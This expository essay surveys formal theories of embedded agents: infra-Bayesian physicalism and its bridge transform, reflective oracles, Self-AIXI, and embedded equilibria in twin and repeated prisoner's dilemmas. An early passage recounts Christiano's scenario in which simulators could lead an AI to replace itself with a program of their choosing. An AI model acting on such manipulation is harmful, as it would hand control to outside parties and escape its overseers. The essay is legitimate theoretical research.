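In her first example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel turns black. Suppose the AI, like AIXI, favours short hypotheses about its percepts, and that "every pixel is black" takes 20 bits to describe. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change at that moment has about $2^{-20}$, or a millionth, of the weight of ordinary physics. Nothing the AI sees before the towel lands can lower this ratio. A physicist would give this hypothesis far less credence, because the camera is one object among many. Writing the same exception in terms of particles would require describing the camera, which might take thousands of bits.

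An agent also can't use theories about its own origins if its hypotheses describe only what it perceives after it starts running. People count it in favour of evolution that it explains why they exist, but this agent's hypotheses don't have to explain why the agent exists.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out a stranger problem. Suppose intelligent beings in another universe simulate the AI and write its inputs somewhere that is easy to describe in their physics. If the bridge rule for their universe is 100 bits shorter, and the rest of the hypothesis is at most as long, the AI will favour the simulation hypothesis by a factor of $2^{100}$. The simulators could then make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program of their choice. The replacement would already have happened by the time the prediction failed. Kosoy admits that this seems absurd at first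 but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

Kosoy and Appel argue that needing a bridge rule may set practical learners back much more than an ideal learner, which would arguably make up for this fixed disadvantage after perhaps a kilobyte's worth of mistakes. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right $n$-digit password needs time that grows exponentially with $n$.

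### Looking for one's own program

Kosoy and Appel's agent has hypotheses that describe the universe entirely from the outside, so it has to find itself in them. It knows its own source code, and it looks for where in the universe that code is running and on what inputs. It should expect to see those inputs.

The agent therefore needs a test for whether the universe is running a program. Kosoy's test is whether the universe would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a robot wants to know whether a theory predicts that the robot will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as input, and supposes first that the program outputs "raise the left hand" and then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the theory describes a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the robot will see a red room.

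The test applies to any computation. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of $7\times 9$. The universe is running this computation if anything physical depends on the answer, such as someone working it out on a calculator or in their head, or laying out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

The theory doesn't count copies of a program. If three robots run the same program on the same input, the theory includes only the fact that the universe runs the program on that input. Kosoy imagines one AI running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, and then on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one.

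If one of the robots sees red and the others don't, the universe runs the program on both inputs. The theory doesn't assign a probability to "I" being the one who sees red, or to Freya waking up in the green room. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent that wants such a probability might need an extra theory of which copy's experience it will have.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

An agent has Knightian uncertainty if it has no grounds for choosing one probability over another. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel build on, represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each policy under the distribution where it does worst, and picks the policy that does best by this measure.

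Averaging over the set of distributions would turn it back into a single distribution. Kosoy illustrates the danger of using a single distribution with a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern, while the odd-numbered ones behave in a way the agent hasn't considered. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as coin tosses can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. If the agent instead has a set of distributions and the true one is in it, the expected result will be at least as good as the worst case it planned for.

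But worst-case reasoning can bring an agent into conflict with its future self. Demski and Garrabrant warn that non-Bayesian agents tend to have this problem. Suppose a robot is about to see an amber or a blue light, each with probability 1/2. After amber, it can take a sure reward of 0.4 or gamble on a reward of 1. It has two theories and no idea how likely either is.

| | Chance that the gamble pays after amber | Reward after blue |
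|---|---|---|
| **Amber is lucky** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Blue is lucky** | 0.1 | 1 |

Before the light comes on, a plan to gamble is worth $0.45$ if amber is lucky and $0.05+0.5=0.55$ if blue is lucky, so its worst case is $0.45$. A plan to take the sure reward is worth $0.2$ or $0.7$ respectively, so its worst case is $0.2$, and the robot plans to gamble. But once it sees amber and ignores the blue case, the gamble's worst case is $0.1$, so it takes the sure $0.4$ instead.

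Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by remembering what each theory promised on the branch that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, a distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and a stored value $b$. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\mapsto\big(\lambda\mu L,\ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big),$$

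where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the total reward. After amber, the stored value is 0 if amber is lucky and 0.5 if blue is lucky. The robot is still comparing 0.45 with 0.2, so it gambles as planned.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the situation doesn't change from step to step. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy) than classical agents. Their results support the worst-case reasoning but don't test physicalism, because the agent doesn't look for itself in a physical theory.

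### The bridge transform

In the formal theory, $\Gamma$ is a set of "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program under consideration. $\Phi$ is a set of physical states or histories, which can differ between hypotheses. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint distributions over $\Gamma\times\Phi$, so it connects program outputs with the state of the world. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability contributes zero loss.

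The smallest example has a single program, A, which faces two closed doors and outputs 0 for "left" or 1 for "right", so $\Gamma=\{0,1\}$. The physical state is the side on which the robot ends up, L or R. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output of A and considers two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Possible pairs of output and state |
|---|---|
| Program A steers the robot | (0, L) and (1, R) |
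| An operator always steers the robot left | (0, L) and (1, L) |

The bridge transform adds to each pair a set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of the outputs that the physical world doesn't rule out. If $\alpha=\{0\}$, the physical world determines that the output is 0, so it is running A. If $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, the physical world rules out neither output, so it isn't running A. The actual output must be in $\alpha$, and replacing it in the pair with any other member of $\alpha$ must give a pair that the hypothesis allows.

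Suppose A steers the robot and the pair is (0, L). If $\alpha$ were $\{0,1\}$, we could change the output to 1 and get (1, L), which the hypothesis excludes. So $\alpha$ must be $\{0\}$, and the universe is running A. If the operator steers the robot, (1, L) is possible, so $\alpha$ can be $\{0,1\}$.

The general definition applies the same test to probabilities. A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ of output, open set and state belongs to the bridge transform of $\Theta$ if it uses only triples with $y\in\alpha$ and if, for every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$,

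$$\text{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi\;(s\times\text{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta.$$

Reading from right to left, we change each output $y$ to $s(y)$, delete the triples whose new output is outside $\alpha$, and drop $\alpha$ from the rest. The result must be a distribution in $\Theta$.

The universe can also run a program with some probability. Suppose the robot has a faulty motor and ends up on the left with probability 0.9 if A outputs 0 and 0.2 if A outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such cases the overlap is the highest possible probability that the program is not running, so the universe runs A with probability at least 0.7.

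This example shows why the agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. If we keep the operator but make the agent certain that A outputs 0, the only possible pair is (0, L). If $\alpha$ were $\{0,1\}$, changing the output to 1 would give (1, L), which this hypothesis excludes. The universe therefore counts as running A, even though the operator ignores it. Kosoy similarly points out that an agent that is sure of the answer to $2+2$ will always find that the universe is running the sum.

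Giving each output a probability of 1/2 hardly helps, because the function that sends both outputs to 0 would give (0, L) a probability of 1, while the hypothesis gives it only 1/2. The universe still runs A under every distribution that passes the test and adds up to 1.

Ordinary probabilities also cause trouble with choices. The agent evaluates "right" by keeping only the distributions in which A outputs 1. Under Knightian uncertainty, some distributions always remain. But if the agent is certain that A outputs 0, only the empty distribution remains, which gives everything a probability of 0. Its expected loss is 0, so if losses are never negative, the option the agent is sure it won't take has the lowest possible expected loss.

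### From programs to percepts

To find itself, the agent includes its own source code $G$ among the programs. The computation $G(h)$ determines what the agent does after history $h$. The agent has experienced $h$ if the universe is running $G$ on $h$ and on every earlier part of $h$.

Suppose there are two such computations, $r$ for what the robot does in a red room and $g$ for what it does in a green one. Each outputs 0 or 1, so there are four computational universes. On one hypothesis, the robot ends up on the left if $r=0$ and on the right if $r=1$, whatever $g$ is. If it is on the left, the largest possible $\alpha$ is $\{(0,0),(0,1)\}$, which fixes $r$ but not $g$. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the robot is in a red room, without any rule about cameras or pixels.

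By this standard, Cai doesn't clearly appear in either of its hypotheses. The middle tile stays black, and none of the tiles depends on what Cai predicts. To find itself, Cai would need a hypothesis in which its calculations leave a physical trace.

The agent chooses in advance a policy that covers every history it might have, as in the updateless theory that Bensinger mentioned. A hypothesis in which nothing runs the agent's program can't affect this choice much, because the agent's output would make no difference if that hypothesis were true. A theory that explains the agent's existence therefore has more effect on what the agent does.

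Someone could run the agent's code on false memories. If the agent took responsibility for its output in such cases, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its output after a history only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of that history, and the actions in the history are the ones the agent would have taken.

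Unlike a bridge rule, the theory requires the agent to know its own source code. A program can obtain its own code by a standard technique called quining, but people can't, and no finite program implements AIXI.

### The monotonicity principle

In the example with the operator, $\alpha$ can be $\{0,1\}$, but $\{0\}$ also passes the test. In general, if a set passes, so does any smaller set that contains the actual output. The agent can be certain that the universe is running a program, but it can never be certain that the universe isn't running it. Kosoy explains that any description of the world may leave out finer details. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields is running the program.

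This severely limits what the agent can want. Suppose it can build a machine that runs the mind of a person in agony. The agent assigns a loss of 10 if this mind is running and 0 if it isn't. If the agent builds the machine, the loss is 10. If it doesn't, the mind may be running anyway, so the worst-case loss is also 10, and the agent has no reason not to build the machine.

Its losses might as well obey the monotonicity principle, that running more programs never makes things worse. For an agent that cares only about whether it experiences a red room (R) and a green room (G), the principle requires

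$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(R)\ge L(RG),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(G)\ge L(RG).$$

For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies can never be bad. One loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose counts only the best-off copy. An agent with this loss function wouldn't pay anything to avoid the unpleasant display in Wei Dai's copying puzzle, because two of the three final robots avoid it anyway. An agent that cares about the world as a whole must rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome.

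Most people would disagree, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel called this odd and offered several responses. The one they found most plausible was that humans are not perfect physicalists. Another was that an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death could really be a belief in an afterlife. They also considered that the formalism might be flawed.

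### Removing the principle

Ogren's modified formalism starts with hypotheses about computational universes and open sets, $\Gamma\times 2^\Gamma$, where $2^\Gamma$ is the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$. The main requirement is that a hypothesis can't rule out an output that it also describes as open. For example, it can't include certainty that $7\times 9=63$ unless something in the universe computes $7\times 9$.

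Ogren uses a "conservative" bridge transform to get such a hypothesis from a physical theory. Kosoy and Appel's "liberal" transform keeps every $\alpha$ that passes the test, while the conservative one starts from the distributions with the largest open sets and adds only what it needs to produce a valid hypothesis. In effect, a program doesn't run unless the theory requires it to. With the operator at the controls, the conservative transform keeps $\{0,1\}$ and drops $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$, so the universe isn't running A.

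The agent can now prefer that a program not run. If its physical theory contains nothing else that depends on the mind in agony, not building the machine has a loss of 0 and building it has a loss of 10.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the largest sets, but they expected this to interfere with learning, and their worry still seems reasonable. Suppose the agent discovers that a screen on the operator's desk shows the output of A. The old description, which mentioned only the robot's position, implied that A wasn't running, but the more detailed one implies that it is. With the liberal transform, extra detail can only narrow the possibilities. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which limits the guarantees anyone can prove about the agent's performance.

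### What Kosoy and Appel can prove

The bridge transform exists for every hypothesis on finite sets, and dropping $\alpha$ from the result gives back the original beliefs. Kosoy and Appel also prove that if the agent has a clean boundary, each policy has the same expected loss as in the standard theory. This remains true if the agent has a computer, provided that the programs on it don't depend on the agent's own behaviour. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis and that applying it again changes nothing.

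These theorems don't show that a physicalist agent learns well. Kosoy and Appel expect it to learn faster because it incurs no penalty for bridge rules, but Kosoy told Filan that they had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses in their article. She thought a simple bound could be proved. If the agent could find out which universe it is in through an experiment that caused no loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

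Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree with each other, because none of them treats its own viewpoint as special. Freya disagreed with Wigner about the coin because she gave more weight to outcomes with more copies of herself, which a physicalist agent doesn't do.

The application to quantum theory is also unfinished. In Kosoy's proposal, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and quantum theory gives the probabilities for each quantity separately. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated. Kosoy believed in 2022 that she could recover all the usual predictions, but had worked out the details only for simple cases. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops a toy model and describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

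It is also unclear whether the theory is as objective as intended. If the agent is certain of a program's output, the universe counts as running that program. But another agent might be unsure of the same output. Kosoy and Appel reply that the first agent's memory is part of the universe, so once the agent has learned the output, something physical depends on that output. A second agent who knew this would have to agree that the program had run. They suggest this could be the basis of a formal account of when agents agree, but they haven't worked one out.

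## Agents that predict themselves along with everything else

Kosoy and Appel's agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own outputs to find itself. But other agents may try to predict it, and it can predict them accurately only if it accounts for their predictions of it. In another line of research, the agent therefore assigns ordinary probabilities to its own actions as well as to everything else.

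### The regress

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to explain the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

If the second player can predict that the first will choose heads, the second will choose tails. But the first can predict that too, so it will choose tails instead. No pair of fixed choices lets both players predict each other correctly and respond well.

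If each player tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. Giving the players a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't help. Players that use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, and the oracle can't in general predict them.

No procedure can predict the output of every program, because someone could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own output and then returns the opposite.

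Classical game theory avoids the regress by letting players randomize. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But the theory starts from a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object, whereas real players are physical things, just as rocks and clouds are.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. Someone gives it a program $M$, which always returns 0 or 1, and a number $p$. The oracle's answer, $O(M,p)$, tells them whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$:

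$$P(M=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

A "liar" program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the program would always return 0 after an answer of 1 and 1 after an answer of 0. The oracle can be consistent only by tossing a fair coin. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

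Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. They then use it to build agents. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$ between 0 and 1. It writes a test program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2},$$

which is more than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ returns 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action that the oracle returns.

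In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and suppose the second player chooses heads with probability $q$. The first player's expected utility is $q$ for heads and $1-q$ for tails, so its test program returns 1 with probability $q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the first player would certainly choose heads. The second player would then certainly choose tails, so $q$ would be zero, a contradiction. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so $q$ must be 1/2. By the same reasoning, the first player also chooses heads with probability 1/2. Both players randomize, although neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

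More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

No computer could run a reflective oracle exactly, but some are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate their answers more and more closely but can never determine how close it is. Another problem, raised in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), is that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. For example, two drivers might each have to choose a side of the road. If both use one oracle, they both drive on the left, and if both use another, they both drive on the right. If each used a different one, each would predict the other wrongly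 and they would crash.

### Beliefs that include the truth

Players usually have to learn about each other. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's policies, update them as they play, and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. They proved that play in a repeated game comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives the true course of play some weight from the start.

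This condition is difficult to meet. Suppose the first player has a list of policies that the second might be following, but the second player's best response to its own beliefs isn't on the list. We can add that policy, but this changes the first player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the second player's list. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to include the best responses of players who use them.

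AIXI doesn't meet the condition when it plays against another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are easier to compute than AIXI itself. Reflective oracles solve this problem. If the hypotheses are programs that can use the oracle, they include agents that use it to plan. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

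Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about the policy it is following. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will behave as it predicts afterwards.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its predictions of its own behaviour can make up for this. It first learns to predict that it will make one-step improvements. Improving on that predicted behaviour amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues later constructed a case in which it never does, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

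Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its own policy only on its actions, and its beliefs about the environment only on its percepts. So if it faces a copy of itself, it learns nothing about what the copy will do from noticing its own tendency to cooperate.

### One set of beliefs about everything

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single set of beliefs about universes. The agent's overall prediction, $\rho$, is the average of the universes' predictions, with each universe $\lambda$ weighted by how likely the agent considers it, $w(\lambda)$. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates these weights on its own actions as well as its percepts, and it evaluates an action by first supposing that it takes that action. Unlike joint AIXI, it can include its actual universe among its hypotheses, because the hypotheses have access to an oracle.

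Meulemans and colleagues call a policy an embedded best response if it maximizes expected reward by this standard. To avoid ratios of $0/0$, they also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning $\rho$ must give every possible history a probability above zero.

If all the universes are deterministic, what the agent will do is already fixed in each one. When the agent supposes that it goes left, it rules out every universe in which it goes right. It picks the action that leaves it with the best universes. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

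### Coupled and decoupled beliefs

A universe that gives every history a positive probability consists of exactly one policy $\pi$ and one environment $\nu$. The agent's beliefs $w$ are decoupled if the policy and environment are independent under $w$, meaning that $w(\pi,\nu)=w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every pair. Otherwise, they are coupled.

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of a game against another agent, and each of them may be a cooperator or a defector. The other agent is part of the first agent's environment, so there are four universes. (Each type has a tiny chance of acting out of character, which keeps every history possible but doesn't noticeably affect the numbers.)

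| | Other agent is a cooperator | Other agent is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **I am a cooperator** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **I am a defector** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

These beliefs are coupled. If they were decoupled and each agent were still equally likely to be either type, all four entries would be 0.25.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the "degree of functional similarity" in a universe by comparing its actual weight with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent:

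$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Here $S$ is $\log_2(0.45/0.25)\approx0.85$ bits for a universe in which the agents match and $\log_2(0.05/0.25)\approx-2.32$ bits for one in which they don't. Its average, $0.9\times0.85-0.1\times2.32\approx0.53$ bits, is the mutual information between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the beliefs are decoupled.

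The name is slightly misleading, because mutual information doesn't distinguish similarity from opposition. If we swapped the columns of the table, so that the other agent was usually the opposite type, the average would still be 0.53 bits. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures any kind of coupling, but they chose the name because they are mainly interested in coupling that comes from similarity.

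Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect agents to be similar. Agents may have a common origin, as do AI systems built from the same model or animals that share genes, or they may independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours short programs also leads to coupling, because a program that describes two similar agents can use the same code for both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior is coupled whichever programming language it uses.

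Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with a decoupled prior behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that models its environment from outside. So an agent doesn't behave differently merely because it predicts its own actions.

Coupling can also improve predictions. Meulemans and colleagues use a known upper limit on an agent's total prediction error in universe $\lambda$, $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$. For a universe with two cooperators, the limit is about 1.15 bits with the coupled beliefs in the table and 2 bits with the decoupled ones. For a universe with one agent of each type, it is 4.32 bits with the coupled beliefs and 2 bits with the decoupled ones. These are only upper limits, but Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the coupled predictions are never worse on average, when the universes are weighted by the agent's own prior.

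### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the first agent, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent that is certain its copy will make the same move expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

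Certainty isn't necessary. An agent with the coupled beliefs above initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the other agent cooperating. If it supposes that it cooperates, this rises to $0.45/(0.45+0.05)=0.9$. If it supposes that it defects, it gives the same probability to the other agent defecting. The values are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.9\times2+0.1\times0=1.8, \qquad \text{defect: } 0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2.$$

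With decoupled beliefs, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever the agent supposes about itself:

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.5\times2+0.5\times0=1, \qquad \text{defect: } 0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2.$$

If the other agent matches the agent's move with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3-2p$, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is more than 3/4.

### Subjective and objective equilibria

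In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium requires only that each policy be a best response to the player's own beliefs, and that nothing that happens contradict those beliefs, so a player can be wrong about what would follow a move it never makes.

This makes little difference in a repeated game where the players see all moves and know their own rewards. Kalai and Lehrer proved that every subjective equilibrium of such a game leads to exactly the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

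Meulemans and colleagues adapt the idea to embedded agents. A set of policies and beliefs is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs about universes.
- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for the histories that the agents' actual policies produce.

Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, given suitable beliefs. But if both agents are certain to cooperate, the probability of either agent's move given that the other defects is $0/0$. Meulemans and colleagues define it as the limit of a sequence of less certain beliefs. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection a probability of $\varepsilon$. If the agent defects, the probability that its twin also defects is $\varepsilon/\varepsilon=1$, however small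 $\varepsilon$ becomes. Defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so the agent cooperates.

But the agent could assign the remaining probability $\varepsilon$ to the case in which it defects and the other cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 3, and mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium. Both series of beliefs approach certainty of mutual cooperation, so the agents cannot tell which is right from what they observe while cooperating.

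In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents fill this gap with a shared probability distribution $q$ over the allowed universes, instead of each filling it individually. They also all know each other's policies and the environment. The distribution $q$ describes how the agents' policies depend on each other, perhaps because the agents are related or because a designer runs the same program on both sides. An agent uses the true probabilities for any action it might take and $q$ for any action it never takes. Its policy must be a best response to the resulting probabilities.

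| | Other policies stay fixed if mine changes | Other policies may change with mine |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response to one's own beliefs** | Subjective Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| **Best response to the true policies and dependencies** | Nash equilibrium | Embedded equilibrium |

If $q$ reflects that the two players are copies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's result, however, some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces, even in simple repeated games.

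Kalai and Lehrer call equilibria like those in the bottom row objective. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the term "common knowledge", because even these equilibria depend on an assumption about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Their choice seems right, because a complete record of two programs that always cooperate doesn't include what either would do if the other defected. Nash equilibrium assumes that the other program would carry on as before, while in embedded equilibrium the answer depends on $q$.

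### When do agents reach these equilibria?

The main convergence theorem applies to embedded agents that play a repeated game forever, see every move and know their own rewards. Each agent's beliefs must contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and each agent must play an embedded best response. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time after which the agents are very likely to be in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is an exact best response to its beliefs, and its probabilities for the rest of the game are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

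In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same set. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this set defects for the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, each agent's probability that the other is a copy is

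$$s=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

It rises because a copy was certain to make the same moves, while an independent player would have made them only by chance. With these rewards, cooperating is better than defecting by $2s-1$, so the agents cooperate once $s$ is more than 1/2.

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$, and $m_k$ is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds. Then $s$ starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. But if $\alpha=0.1$ and $m_k$ never falls below 0.15, $s$ never exceeds 0.43, and the agents defect forever. The agents are exact copies in both cases, so whether they cooperate depends on how likely they initially thought it was that they were copies.

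Meulemans and colleagues obtain the grain of truth in two ways, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of oracle called the reflective universal inductor. The new oracle answers questions about the agent's own overall prediction $\rho$, which is an average over programs that can consult the same oracle, so Meulemans and colleagues had to prove that a consistent $\rho$ exists. When programs run forever without an output, the new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's method than reflective oracles do, but all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

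Either way, the ideal agents are incomputable and must all share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency", because the oracle fixes mutually compatible predictions before the agents interact. They expect any practical approximation would probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker in more realistic settings, where agents see different things and have to learn their rewards. These agents converge to a related equilibrium that allows for their private information. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, a robot that always goes left may believe that if it ever went right, it would turn out to live in a universe without rewards.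 It never goes right, so it never learns that this is false. Random exploration could correct the belief but could also destroy the robot.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say the twin should defect, because its move doesn't affect the copy's and defecting gains it 1 whatever the copy does. Even an agent with the coupled beliefs in the table would keep the probability of 0.5 for both options when planning, and so would defect.

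Reflective oracles don't settle the dispute, because Fallenstein and colleagues use them to build causal agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if we divide the rewards by 3 to keep utilities between 0 and 1, defecting yields 1/3 more utility however likely the copy is to cooperate. The test program therefore favours defection with probability $(1/3+1)/2=2/3$. This is more than 1/2, so both agents defect, even though each can predict the other perfectly.

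Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it is modelling, because its action is an intervention that changes what the system would have done by itself. When the agent is part of the system, its deliberation is one of the system's processes, and nothing intervenes from outside. If the agent treated its action as an intervention, it would discard evidence about similar agents, predict less accurately, and receive a reward of 1 instead of 2.

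This is a good argument for making predictions this way, but a causal theorist can accept the predictions and still deny that they should guide the choice. The model also gives the causal theorist some support. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, the agents in each universe choose independently, given their policies and the history. Their moves are linked only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. If it learned the other agent's policy in some other way, so that its own move gave it no further evidence, it would defect too.

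Meulemans and colleagues show that two agents that model their environment from outside can also learn to cooperate, if each initially gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. Each would wrongly think that its own move causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's beliefs are easier to justify, because a universe with two identical agents is simple to describe, whereas a copying environment is an ad hoc hypothesis.

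### Cooperation between trained agents

Some of the same researchers have since trained neural networks to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. It had to work out which kind of opponent it was facing from the opponent's moves.

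The experiments used two training methods. One, inspired by the theory of embedded agents, uses a single model to predict actions, observations and rewards, and the other is a standard reinforcement learning method. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. But they learned to defect if they trained only against each other or knew from the start who their opponent was.

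Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to agents trying to extort each other. Agents that face varied opponents learn to adapt during a game, which lets an opponent push them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately. They first trained an agent to adapt, then trained others to exploit it. When they finally let two of the exploiters train against each other, the two learned to cooperate.

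A causal decision theorist has no objection to this kind of cooperation, because each agent's moves affect what the other does later. The twin prisoner's dilemma has only one round, so the agents can't influence each other. The results also don't show that predicting oneself helps, since agents trained with the standard method cooperated without a joint model of their actions and observations.

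## A person told in advance what she will choose

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues assign probabilities to their own acts, but nobody tells them which act they will take. Being told is itself an event that can change the choice, so a prediction may be correct only if the person it concerns doesn't hear it.

### An act with no correct announcement

Suppose a woman is about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and she always does the opposite of what anyone tells her she will do. A predictor has to hand her a written prediction a minute before she chooses.

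| What the predictor writes | What she eats |
|---|---|
| Porridge | Prunes |
| Prunes | Porridge |

Her breakfast is still predictable, even though neither slip is correct. Suppose the predictor writes "porridge" whenever it can't find a correct answer. An engineer watching from upstairs can work out that the predictor will write "porridge" and that she will eat prunes. The predictor can work this out too, but if it wrote "prunes", she would eat porridge.

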